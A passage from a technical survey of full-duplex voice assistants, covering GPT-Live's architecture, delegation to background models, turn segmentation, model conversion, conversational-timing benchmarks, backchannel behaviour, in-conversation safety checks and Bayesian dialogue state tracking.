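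Removing the detector created new engineering problems. In a turn-based system, a short processing delay makes the user wait slightly longer for a reply, but in a continuous one it can leave an audible gap in the middle of a word. Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI gave audio its own path through the system, so that a slow search delays its own result but not the audio.

Long calls posed another problem, because a model's context can hold only a limited amount of conversation. Shortening the context takes time, and the model must then process the new version from the beginning. OpenAI therefore prepares a second copy of the model with the shortened context while the first copy keeps talking, then switches to the second once it is ready.

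OpenAI tested GPT-Live by running it silently on a growing share of real voice sessions while the old system gave the spoken replies. The engineers learned that they had to plan capacity around the number of open sessions rather than requests, because a full-duplex session sends audio constantly, even when nobody is speaking.

Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September, at $0.05 per minute for the voice model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, a test of pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems.

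In exchange, developers lose some control. According to LiveKit's documentation, an application can't start, cancel or shorten GPT-Live's responses. It can stop playing the audio to the user, but the model will keep talking until it stops on its own. Developers can prompt the model to behave differently, for example to yield when interrupted, but OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns that such instructions don't precisely control when it stops. The API still offers turn detection for applications that need explicit turns.

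Other companies also offer continuous conversation. In January 2026, NVIDIA released PersonaPlex, an open-weights model that adds voice and role control to Moshi. NVIDIA has since published another full-duplex model, Nemotron VoiceChat. When GPT-Live launched, it did not yet support camera or screen sharing, which Google's Gemini Live already combined with continuous conversation.

### Handing hard work to a slower model

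A full-duplex model that works in 80 ms slices must process each one in under 80 ms on average, or it will fall further and further behind. Thinking Machines' TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time. The company has larger models but says they are too slow to serve this way.

In both companies' systems, the speaking model therefore delegates hard requests to a slower background model and keeps the conversation going. In Thinking Machines' system, the background model receives the whole conversation, not just a question. The interaction model can keep listening and talking while it waits, then work the results into the conversation.

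GPT-Live delegates work to a backend by producing a special token. The token doesn't specify the task, according to Pipecat's documentation, so Pipecat's software sends the backend a transcript of everything since the previous delegation, and the backend infers the request from it. Developers can also let OpenAI's service supply the context, or assemble it themselves from transcripts and saved records.

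So the voice model doesn't have to summarize the request correctly. If a user asks for flights on "Tuesday, no, Wednesday", the backend receives the correction in the transcript. But it has to interpret that transcript, which may contain recognition errors. OpenAI advises developers to keep enough history for the backend to interpret a reply like "yes" or a correction like "Thursday, not Friday".

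The voice model can fill a short wait with conversation, but not an indefinite one. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI sets up the background model and loads the initial context at the start of a call, before the user asks for anything, and then keeps the session open for later requests. By default, Pipecat abandons a delegation after 120 seconds and notifies the voice model that the work could not be completed.

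A developer-run backend can send GPT-Live information in two main ways. It can send commentary, which GPT-Live rephrases and says aloud, or silent context, which GPT-Live can use later. For example, while searching for Wednesday flights, the backend might report, as silent context, that the search is under way and nothing has been booked. GPT-Live could then answer accurately if the user asked how the search was going.

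The assistant's speech can fail to match what the backend has done. A voice model may say "I'm checking that" without having started any backend work, and the backend may finish a task without the user hearing the result. OpenAI therefore tells developers to follow the spoken conversation using the transcript and audio of the assistant's speech, not the backend's status.

Research on open models shows that information can get lost when a result returns to the speaking model. MoshiRAG, a version of Moshi that can look things up, compresses retrieved text and adds it to the stream of user audio. Go, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Spanning* that this can distort exact figures and that the model may mistake the added material for something the user said.

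Their alternative inserts the text itself into the model's sequence. During the insertion, the assistant's audio stream contains silence and the user's contains a steady tone, so the model can detect that nobody is speaking. The model processes the whole insertion in one pass. At one token per frame, this pass and the next step of speech together took 62 ms for an insertion of 256 frames, which fits within an 80 ms slice, but 86 ms for 600 frames, which is too long.

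On a set of school-level maths problems, the GPT-4.1 backend gave Go and colleagues' model a correct reference for 75.7% of questions, and the model answered 67.4% correctly. The corresponding figures for MoshiRAG were 70.8% and 43.2%. The spoken answers were therefore correct less often than the references, by about 8 percentage points in Go and colleagues' model and nearly 28 in MoshiRAG.

However, the new model was worse at conversation. It took the floor in 86.1% of synthetic pauses, compared with 58.4% for PersonaPlex, the model Go and colleagues started from. It also responded more slowly after an interruption, in 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4.

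### Turning continuous talk into messages

GPT-Live doesn't need turns, but much of the software around it does. ChatGPT displays a conversation as a list of messages, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also work on messages. A server therefore has to divide the continuous, sometimes overlapping speech into separate messages.

Uberti and Malkani explain that the server uses partial transcripts and timing to estimate who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message's words, timing and even speaker can change as more audio arrives. Once someone has held the floor long enough for a confident estimate, the server makes the message final.

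If the assistant says "mm-hmm" while the user is describing a trip, the server should usually keep the user's message in one piece. If the assistant interrupts to say that Portugal does use the euro, the interruption should probably be its own message. When the user speaks during the assistant's answer, the server tries to keep the displayed answer coherent.

As with end-of-turn detection, the server must balance speed against certainty. Finalising messages too soon breaks the history into fragments, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions. The screen shows a speculative one that the server can still revise, and the analytics system receives only the final record.

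So OpenAI still has to judge where turns begin and end, but the live audio no longer depends on that judgment. A mistake might put a sentence in the wrong message, but it won't make the assistant interrupt the user.

### When a delegated request goes out of date

A user can change their mind while the background model is still working. For example, they might say "no, Wednesday" after the assistant has delegated a search for Tuesday flights. The voice model may respond immediately, but according to OpenAI's documentation, interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work like this search running, and the developer's application must decide whether to cancel it.

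OpenAI suggests prompting GPT-Live to delegate again when a correction changes work already requested. If a user changes a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, the application should use Wednesday for all further work and ignore any results for Tuesday. If the backend has already started to book a Tuesday flight, the application should try to cancel it, and the assistant should wait for the backend to confirm the cancellation before saying the booking is cancelled.

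An application can discard old results more easily when the developer runs the backend, because it can check each result before passing it to the voice model. OpenAI recommends this arrangement for developers who need to discard some results. When OpenAI's service runs the backend, results can go straight to the voice model.

Catching an outdated result early matters because, as LiveKit notes, an application can add to GPT-Live's context during a session but can't remove anything. If the Tuesday flights enter the context, the application can only add a correction and rely on the model to follow it.

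Similarly, an application can send GPT-Live an instruction to drop a subject, which may interrupt its speech, but the backend will keep working unless the application stops it separately. If the confirmation of a flight booking gets lost, the application must also check whether the booking went through before trying again, or it may book the flight twice.

### Teaching an existing model to listen while it speaks

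Training a full-duplex model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have converted strong turn-based models. Chang and colleagues converted Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, in two stages.

The first stage dealt with its audio encoder, the part that turns sound into a form the language model can use. The original encoder uses later sounds to interpret earlier ones, which it can't do when the later sounds haven't happened yet. Chang and colleagues trained a copy to produce nearly the same results without using any sound after the current slice.

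In the second stage, they taught the model when to speak and when to stop. They placed ordinary turn-based dialogues on a timeline and made the next user turn interrupt the assistant in half of the transitions. In the other half, the user's turn followed the assistant's either immediately or after a silence.

Most slices in such training data call for no words, so a model can score well in training by rarely speaking. Chang and colleagues therefore weighted the tokens for starting a reply and for being interrupted 20 times as heavily as a normal word, and the token for "no word here" one-twentieth as heavily. In a test on a smaller model, removing both adjustments cut the share of finished turns that received a reply from 100% to 62.2%.

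The converted model reacts quickly but answers less well. VoiceBench, a set of tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and safety, gives a score out of 100:

| Slice length | VoiceBench | Average delay before replying | Pauses without a premature reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 70.1 | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
| 160 ms | 67.8 | 0.54 s | 19.0% |
| 320 ms | 71.6 | 0.71 s | 25.5% |
| 640 ms | 71.3 | 1.01 s | 55.1% |
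| 1,040 ms | 73.0 | 1.38 s | 61.6% |
| Original, turn-based | 86.8 | – | – |

Short slices account for little of the drop in VoiceBench scores. The model lost nearly 14 points with slices longer than a second, and only about 3 more with 80 ms slices. The losses also varied by task. At 80 ms, its score for answering factual questions in different accents fell from 68.5 to 64.5, while its score for following precise instructions fell from 80.7 to 37.2. These results suggest that much of the loss came from the additional training, which used mostly simple conversations, rather than from listening while speaking.

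Slice length had a much larger effect on pauses. With 80 ms slices, the model wrongly started speaking in almost four out of five pauses. Longer slices reduced these errors, but at 1,040 ms the user had to wait well over a second for a reply.

Chen and colleagues started from the same Qwen model but left its original weights unchanged and trained only 97 million additional parameters. This took about 30 hours on a single processor. Moshi, by comparison, was trained on millions of hours of audio. Every 80 ms, Chen and colleagues' model produces either a piece of a word or a timing token, such as one for taking or giving up its turn to speak.

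A small set of hand-written rules blocks choices that make no sense. For instance, while the assistant is silent, the model can only stay silent or take the floor, so it can't produce a stray word. Of the open full-duplex systems Chen and colleagues compared, theirs was the least likely to take the floor during a pause, produced the most backchannels, and was the most accurate on spoken tasks.

Reinforcement learning is another way to improve timing. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model generate several continuations of a stretch of conversation, then trains it towards those that score best. This lets developers reward good timing directly, without a recording of the ideal response.

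### Whether one model should do everything

Thinking Machines argues that interaction will improve as models become more intelligent only if it is part of the model. The company cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. On this view, hand-built components such as turn detectors will fall behind, while a larger interaction model will be smarter and better to work with.

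Some evidence supports part of this claim. Lu and colleagues point out that external modules add delay and that developers don't train them together with the language model. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* adds that conventional pipelines can't start speaking almost immediately after the user finishes, because they wait for silence. GPT-Live's improvement on Full-Duplex-Bench also fits the argument, although OpenAI changed more than the turn detector between the two models.

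The claim about scale is harder to assess. A good test would be to train the same design at several sizes and check whether timing improves along with intelligence. Thinking Machines expects it will, but its larger models can't yet run fast enough.

Speed also constrains smaller models. Chang and colleagues' converted model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Even on a high-end graphics processor, it needed 57 ms of every 80 ms slice. Faster chips will help, but they will also let background models do more in the same time.

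Delegation is itself a modular design, so developers can improve an assistant by replacing one part. GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its predecessor scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts, it scored 75.2% and its predecessor 0.7%. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* attributes the biggest gains to tasks that GPT-Live passed to GPT-5.5. The API now lets developers choose GPT-6 Astra as the backend, which can improve an assistant's reasoning without changing the voice model.

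Separate components can also handle timing well. Voice activity projection, which only forecasts who will speak, did best among the TURNBENCH systems with few false alarms. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) presents a timing controller that can make a turn-based speech model full-duplex or improve the timing of a model that is already full-duplex. A developer can change when such an assistant speaks by adjusting the controller, without retraining the model that writes the answers.

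Chen and colleagues' system falls between the two approaches because the language model decides when to speak but hand-written rules limit its options. It did better on pauses than several models that had learned turn-taking entirely from audio. There is therefore a much stronger case for giving the timing decision continuous access to both sound and meaning than for putting everything into one network.

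### Safeguards while the assistant is talking

A text assistant can check a whole answer before showing it, but a full-duplex assistant has often said half a sentence before the rest is known. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the model towards a safer response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

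Developers who use the API can add their own checks, for instance by monitoring the transcript and sending GPT-Live an instruction to change the subject. OpenAI notes that the system's acknowledgment of such an instruction doesn't mean the model has finished speaking. The backend may also still be working, so developers who want to prevent a harmful action have to block it as well as redirect the conversation.

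OpenAI also tested whether GPT-Live-1 responds appropriately to users who may be becoming emotionally reliant on it. One set of tests used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, and focused on cases that the previous voice mode had not handled ideally. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, lower than its predecessor's 0.88 (higher is better).

OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. But it had picked the cases to target the old model's weaknesses, which should have favoured the new model, so even a small drop is some cause for concern. On a second set, made up of difficult cases presented in artificial speech, both GPT-Live models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category.

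These tests measure how the model responds to particular prompts. They can't show whether people come to depend more on an assistant that says "mhmm" as they talk and waits while they think, because that dependence could take weeks or months to emerge. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it said it was also introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance.

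## Handling interruptions, acknowledgements and background speech

Suppose the assistant is reading out flights to Lisbon when it hears another sound. The user may be saying "mm-hmm", or "wait, nothing before nine", or asking someone else to feed the cat. The sound could also be coming from the television. The assistant should stop only for "wait, nothing before nine", but these sounds can be hard to tell apart in the first few hundred milliseconds.

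An assistant can make two errors when it hears speech while talking. If it stops when the user isn't interrupting, the user has to wait for it to resume or ask it to go on. If it keeps talking when the user is interrupting, they have to repeat themselves and may sit through an answer they no longer want. Waiting for more evidence before stopping makes the first error less common but the second more common.

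Most overlaps in the Switchboard calls were backchannels, and newer recordings show a similar imbalance. For *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (2026), Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues collected 20 hours of unscripted English conversation and looked for moments when a listener spoke while the other person was mid-thought. They found 1,896 backchannels, 334 interruptions, and 361 contributions of a third kind, such as supplying a word the speaker was looking for. An AI model sorted these, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 49 of 60 cases.

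Because backchannels far outnumber interruptions, even a good detector can make an assistant stop by mistake often. At the rates Jiang and colleagues measured for voice activity projection, an assistant using it would stop for about 316 of the 334 interruptions and 203 of the 1,896 backchannels, so roughly two in five stops would be mistakes.

### The right response to each sound

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, set out what an assistant should do in four situations:

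- If the user interrupts with a new request, it should stop quickly and respond to the request.
- If the user produces a backchannel, it should keep talking.
- If the user is talking to someone else, it should keep talking, though it may briefly check whether the user meant the assistant.
- If the speech comes from someone in the background, it should keep talking.

The words alone are often enough to tell an interruption from a backchannel. Sound can also help identify background speech and speech the user directs at someone else. A user's voice becomes quieter and more muffled when they turn away to talk to another person, and a stranger across the room has a different voice. An assistant that receives only a transcript doesn't have this evidence.

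When a listener speaks during someone's turn, the speaker may stop, carry on, or use what the listener said and keep talking. Lu and colleagues call the third option adapting within the turn. In one of their recordings, a speaker is trying to remember a name, the listener supplies it, and the speaker says the name and continues talking about it. In the cases they compared, speakers adapted to 68% of helpful contributions like this one and 46% of interruptions. They gave up the floor in only 39% of interruptions.

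Those figures probably overstate slightly how often people keep talking when interrupted, because Lu and colleagues counted failed attempts to take the floor as interruptions. Users may also expect an assistant to stop talking more readily than a friend would. But stopping isn't always the most helpful response. If the user says "direct ones only" while the assistant is reading the list of flights, it could skip to the direct flights and keep going.

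Lu and colleagues then had PersonaPlex take over the speaker's side of the same conversations. It adapted to only 35% of the helpful contributions, carried on as if nobody had spoken in 42% of cases, and gave up its turn in 23%. Adapting was the hardest response to identify. When the automated judge applied that label, a human reviewer agreed about 69% of the time. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and the study covers only one model.

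### Producing acknowledgements and early answers

An assistant also has to decide when to produce backchannels, such as "mhm", itself. A full-duplex model can produce them the same way it produces ordinary speech. Chen and colleagues' system treats a backchannel as a very short turn. While the user is talking, the model produces a token that ends its silence, then "mhm", then a token that starts a new silence.

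Further training can make backchannels more frequent. *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) compared PersonaPlex with a version given extra reinforcement learning. The second version produced backchannels almost three times as often, but on the same clips it wrongly took the floor only slightly more often, in 22% of clips compared with 20%.

More backchannels aren't necessarily better. *RESPOND*, a Microsoft framework by Lee, Panay and colleagues, leaves the amount to the designer. It uses a running transcript of the user's speech to predict when and how to interject. It can produce a backchannel or make an early turn claim, which means contributing something relevant before the user has finished their turn.

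The designer can separately set how often the assistant acknowledges the user and how readily and assertively it contributes early. A brainstorming assistant might have both set high, while a counselling assistant might acknowledge the user often but rarely start talking early.

Answering before the user finishes is riskier than giving a backchannel (a brief acknowledgement), because the assistant has to guess the rest of the user's sentence. One example of an assistant with this problem is OverlapBot, a text chatbot that Kim, Chang and Bak (2025) describe in *Text Overlap*. They built it after watching seven pairs of people chat through an interface that showed each person's typing as it happened. People typed acknowledgements such as "yeah" while their partner was still writing, and sometimes answered questions before their partner had finished asking.

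OverlapBot reads the user's unfinished message and makes three decisions in order:

1. It chooses whether to wait or overlap.
2. If it overlaps, it chooses between an acknowledgement and an answer.
3. It writes the words.

In one example, a user can't remember who directed a film, and the chatbot saves time by supplying the name before the user has finished typing. The user then starts to ask for more of the director's films, and the chatbot begins a list too early, before the user adds that they want only horror films.

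Eighteen people tried OverlapBot and a conventional chatbot. With OverlapBot, users sent 72% more messages and the bot sent 130% more, and both sides' messages were shorter. Participants said OverlapBot felt more efficient and more like talking to a person, though some found its answers less structured. More messages don't prove that people got more done, especially since some of OverlapBot's messages were only acknowledgements. The conventional chatbot's model also lacked OverlapBot's extra training, so overlap wasn't the only difference between the two.

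### How users react to the noises

In a user study by Arora and colleagues, earlier speech systems rarely produced backchannels (short acknowledgements such as "mhmm") and sometimes interrupted too aggressively. ChatGPT's voice mode has since been criticized for producing too many backchannels. OpenAI says GPT-Live uses "mhmm" to show that it is paying attention, but some people dislike such sounds.

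TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, by Becca Caddy, describes conversations with three of the latest ChatGPT voices. Caddy counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes. After three long "hmmms" in a row, Caddy could no longer concentrate on the answer. Caddy disliked the voices but still slipped into a more natural way of talking.

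Caddy is one reviewer and was looking for irritations. The count includes hesitations in the assistant's own answers, which are not backchannels. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to OpenAI's previous voice mode, but they were judging whole conversations, so they may have disliked the noises too.

Caddy also worries that people may mistake a human-sounding voice for understanding. An assistant's "mm-hmm" is much weaker evidence of understanding than a person's if the model has learned only the timing of the sound.

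### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

Developers often measure these skills with Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recorded user speech to an assistant and analyses the assistant's audio. The first version, which Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, has four tests:

- Pause handling: the user pauses mid-turn, and the assistant should stay silent. Some clips are synthetic, and others come from CANDOR, a collection of real video calls.
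- Backchannelling: the user talks for a while, and the assistant should acknowledge them without taking over.
- Smooth turn-taking: the user finishes, and the assistant should reply promptly.
- User interruption: the user cuts in, and the assistant should respond to the new request.

The main measure is the take-over rate, the share of clips in which the assistant gives any response other than a backchannel. This rate should be low in the first two tests and high in the last two, where the benchmark also measures how long the assistant takes to respond. The benchmark records how often the assistant produces backchannels and how closely their timing matches that of human listeners. A language model rates the content of replies to interruptions from 0 to 5.

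Version 1.5 tests the four kinds of overlap with synthetic speech: 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to someone else and 100 stretches of background speech. Lin and colleagues imitated a user turning away by lowering the volume by 8 decibels, weakening the high frequencies and adding reflections. The background speech uses a different voice and is 15 decibels quieter.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then uses a transcript to classify what the assistant did next as responding to the overlapping speech, resuming what it was saying, expressing confusion, or doing something else, such as falling silent. The benchmark also measures how soon the assistant stopped talking after the overlap began and how soon it spoke again after the overlap ended.

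Lin and colleagues tested five systems in 2025. The table gives the share of clips in which each made the right choice:

| Overlap and right response | Freeze-Omni | Moshi | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Nova Sonic | GPT-4o Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption: respond | 72% | 50% | 33% | 24% | 78% |
| Backchannel: resume | 80% | 6% | 93% | 98% | 70% |
| Talk to someone else: resume | 25% | 19% | 99% | 90% | 2% |
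| Background speech: resume | 25% | 7% | 30% | 98% | 4% |

GPT-4o Realtime and Amazon's Nova Sonic made opposite errors. GPT-4o Realtime stopped about 0.2 seconds after any of the four sounds began, barely long enough to hear a syllable. It handled interruptions best but answered almost all the background speech. Nova Sonic ignored nearly everything it should have ignored, but it kept talking after 71% of interruptions and took more than two seconds to stop.

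An assistant that resumes after a backchannel may still have paused awkwardly. GPT-4o Realtime resumed after 70% of backchannels, but on average it stopped talking 0.21 seconds into the sound. Across the backchannel clips, it took an average of 1.3 seconds to speak again after the user finished. A user who said "mm-hmm" would often have heard the assistant break off for no apparent reason.

### Recent scores

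Newer systems do much better. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article in The Batch, reports Thinking Machines' own benchmark results for TML-Interaction-Small. On version 1.5 of the benchmark, the model's average quality score was 77.8, compared with 47.8 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and 45.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. On version 1, it responded in 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 and 0.57 for Gemini, both on faster settings.

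Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* uses selected tests from both versions. GPT-Live-1 scored 97.3% with one backend model and 94.9% with another. Among open models, PersonaPlex scored 91.0%, Moshi 61.0% and Nemotron VoiceChat 52.9%.

On this leaderboard, GPT-Live-1 is barely ahead of GPT-Realtime-2.1, which scored 95.7% at its high setting. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Live-1 led by 30 points and responded much faster. The two evaluations may have used different parts of the benchmark or weighted speed differently.

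StepAudio 3 Realtime had the leaderboard's top score, 98.9%, but Artificial Analysis found that it took 8.83 seconds to start speaking, compared with 1.24 seconds for the higher-scoring version of GPT-Live-1. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score for conversational behaviour and still respond too slowly for a comfortable conversation.

### Answering every turn and most pauses

A fast response can also be misleading, because an assistant can reply quickly by treating every silence as the end of a turn. With 80 ms slices, Qwen3-Omni-D2, Chang and colleagues' converted version of Qwen3-Omni, answered 99.2% of finished turns but also interrupted the user at most pauses.

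The two rates are more informative together. If a model takes the floor just as often during pauses as after finished turns, its decision doesn't depend on whether the user has finished. The larger the difference between the rates, the better the model distinguishes the two. These figures come from Chang and colleagues' tests, with the difference added:

| Model | Finished turns answered | Pauses interrupted | Difference | Average delay before replying |
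|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 2-D2 (100 ms slices) | 100% | 25.5% | 74.5 points | 0.75 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 75.6% | 8.8% | 66.8 points | 1.92 s |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 27.8% | 57.9 points | 5.57 s |
| Nemotron VoiceChat | 91.6% | 39.8% | 51.8 points | 0.58 s |
| PersonaPlex | 99.2% | 68.1% | 31.1 points | 0.35 s |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 (80 ms slices) | 99.2% | 78.7% | 20.5 points | 0.52 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 34.5% | 30.6% | 3.9 points | 0.29 s |
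| Moshi | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.62 s |

Moshi has a perfect score for answering finished turns because it started speaking in every clip, including those where the user had only paused. Qwen3-Omni-D2 does better, but a user who often stopped to think would still find it exhausting.

Chang and colleagues converted LLaMA-Omni 2 with the same method and training conversations, and it interrupted only a third as many pauses as the Qwen version. Short slices and the conversion method therefore can't fully explain the interruptions. But the LLaMA version gives much weaker answers, scoring 34.7 on VoiceBench against the Qwen version's 70.1.

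Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and test. PersonaPlex started its turn during 68.1% of synthetic pauses in Chang and colleagues' tests, 58.4% in Go and colleagues' and 30.7% in Kim's. Differences in how researchers ran the model may explain this spread, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

Little evidence from products is public. One exception comes from Speak, which found in early evaluations of GPT-Live-1 that its language tutor interrupted almost 80% less often. This is encouraging for learners, who need time to think.

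The figure comes from OpenAI's own launch announcement, which doesn't give the number of learners or the original rate of interruptions. An 80% reduction could be a fall from 50% of turns to 10%, which would greatly improve a lesson, or from 5% to 1%, which might go unnoticed. OpenAI also doesn't report how long learners waited for a reply after they finished speaking.

### Is there one right moment to speak?

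Full-Duplex-Bench counts a take-over as correct only if the user has finished speaking. People wouldn't score perfectly under this rule. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* applied the measures from the benchmark's first version to real French conversations, treating one of the two people as the assistant. In telephone calls, mostly between friends and relatives, the person in the assistant's role took over in 19.3% of pauses and after 77.3% of finished turns. In hotel-booking conversations, where a hidden human operator played the assistant, the figures were 4.0% and 99.0%.

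A system can also do well on pauses by being slow. A simple English pipeline in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* took the floor in only 0.9% of pauses on the English benchmark, far less often than the people on the telephone. But it replied after an average of 7.2 seconds and answered barely half of the finished turns.

In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue that the right moment to speak depends on what the other speaker intends. They collected 9,728 conversational moments and had at least three people label each with one of six intentions. The speaker might want an immediate answer, want a considered answer, intend to keep talking, be asking a rhetorical question, be inviting the listener to join in, or have abandoned the sentence.

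The right time to respond depends heavily on which of these intentions the speaker has. The annotators accepted silence 5% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer and 90% of the time when the speaker was holding the floor. When the speaker was inviting the listener to join in, 72% of human responses began before the speaker had finished.

Shamsaie and Modarressi score an assistant against this human timing. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a person would have responded by time *t*, and let *y* be the time at which the assistant responds. The penalty is

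∫ *w*(*t*) × (*F*(*t*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *t*])² d*t*

The term **1**[*y* ≤ *t*] is 0 until the assistant responds and 1 from then on. The weight *w*(*t*) is larger at moments when people with that intention usually get a response. The calculation runs from 2 seconds before the end of the turn to 5 seconds after it.

When the user is holding the floor, a person would probably stay silent, so the human curve *F* never rises above 0.1. If the assistant replies after 0.3 seconds, the squared difference is at least 0.9² = 0.81 from then on. If it stays silent, the squared difference is never more than 0.1² = 0.01. When the user wants an immediate answer, *F* climbs to about 0.95, so silence scores worse than replying. Where the annotators disagree about the intention, the score uses a weighted mixture of the human curves.

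The best of eleven systems scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. Most systems replied quickly whatever the speaker intended and rarely managed the early, cooperative overlaps that people use. The new score ranked the systems substantially differently from the older measures. It also matched human judgments better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.46, where 1 means the same order.

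Shamsaie and Modarressi also gave each system a profile of the speaker, including how long they usually pause. In 38% of cases the conversation alone left the speaker's intention unclear, and the profile made it clear in more than half of those. But replacing a speaker's profile with someone else's hardly changed what the systems did, so a user who habitually pauses for two seconds would apparently be treated the same as one who never does.

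### Recorded users and live ones

A recording can't react when the assistant cuts in, whereas a real user may stop, complain or start again. The benchmark therefore detects the first mistake but doesn't measure how much trouble it causes or whether the assistant recovers. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* also criticises the benchmark's first version for testing single turns, mostly in English, with a fixed set of clips.

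*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) replaces the recordings with an automated examiner that talks with the assistant over several turns. The examiner works through a series of goals at a fast or slow pace, in everyday tasks, corrections, safety situations and conversations where the assistant must keep track of people or things. This can reveal problems that build up over a conversation. But because the examiner is software, it may not react to a bad interruption the way an annoyed person would. Version 3 uses recordings again, this time of real people hesitating and correcting themselves.

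Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. Jiang and colleagues complain that each benchmark defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way. The scripted interruptions in version 1.5 are new requests that the assistant should answer, while Lu and colleagues count any attempt to take the floor as an interruption. An assistant that yields half the time would do poorly on the first test, even though it would yield more often than a person does on the second.

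### Following instructions about when to speak

A student may want a tutor to point out a mistake immediately, while someone describing a bereavement may want to talk without interruption. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether systems can change their timing when told to.

Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 912 test cases in 29 scenarios. Each case includes an instruction to listen silently, give backchannels at certain moments, interrupt when something specific happens, continue through the user's backchannels, or acknowledge the user's interruptions and adjust. They often paired one conversation with several instructions, so that the right behaviour changed with the instruction.

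The user's speech is synthetic, but its timing depends on the assistant. The test software normally waits for 1.5 seconds of silence before starting the next user turn, and it plays each interruption three seconds after the assistant starts speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judges from a timed transcript whether the assistant followed the instruction.

Google's Gemini Live did best of the six systems, following 64.4% of instructions, and PersonaPlex came second with 47.0%. Gemini Live gave backchannels as instructed in half the cases, while no other system did so in more than 12.5%. None of the six followed more than 11.7% of the instructions to interrupt.

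Tang and colleagues also ran the cases without instructions, to see how much of each score came from the system's default behavior. Most systems did well at continuing to speak through backchannels, but instructing them to do so made no significant difference. Instructing Gemini Live to give backchannels raised its score by 42.5 percentage points, but its results still ranged from 100% when users checked whether it was paying attention to 0% when it had to respond at the boundaries between clauses.

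So asking an assistant to behave differently often isn't enough. Explicit controls like RESPOND's dials may work better, because they don't rely on the conversational model to turn a written instruction into precise timing.

Interrupting to correct the user was especially difficult. Gemini Live never did so correctly when Tang and colleagues instructed it to interrupt if the user stated something false, though it succeeded every time they told it to listen quietly to the same kind of conversation. It would probably not have corrected the trip-planning user's remark about the euro, at least until the user stopped talking.

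## Working out what the user wants, and when to ask

An assistant that times every reply perfectly can still search for the wrong flights, because the user's words are only evidence of what they want. The speech recogniser may transcribe those words incorrectly, and the user may leave out something important, such as whether they care more about the fare or the arrival time.

A system can handle uncertainty about what the user wants by keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and updating it as evidence arrives.

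### Updating a belief about a goal

Let *b*(*g*) be the probability that the user has goal *g*, and let *P*(*o* | *g*) be the probability of the system observing *o* if *g* really is the goal. After the observation, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

*b*′(*g*) = *P*(*o* | *g*) × *b*(*g*) / ∑ *P*(*o* | *h*) × *b*(*h*)

The sum covers every possible goal *h*, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

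Suppose a user wants to fly on either Tuesday or Thursday, and both are equally likely at first. The street is noisy, so the speech recogniser gets the day right only 70% of the time. If it outputs "Tuesday", the probability of Tuesday rises from 50% to 70%. If the user repeats the request and the recogniser outputs "Tuesday" again, the probability becomes 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 84%.

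The second step assumes that the two recognition errors are independent. If the recogniser has trouble with this user's accent, it may make the same mistake twice, so the repetition is weaker evidence.

### Slots and dialogue state tracking

Spoken dialogue systems used this method long before large language models. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) notes that speech recognisers of the time got 15 to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces. Conventional systems followed a flow chart and kept only one interpretation of what the user had said, so a single error could send the conversation down the wrong branch.

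The statistical systems that Young and colleagues review usually describe a goal as a set of slots, such as destination, day and departure time. Working out the slots' values as the conversation proceeds is called dialogue state tracking. The update combines four models:

- The observation model gives the probability of the recogniser's output, given what the user actually said.
- The user model gives the probability that someone with a particular goal would say that, given what the system has just said.
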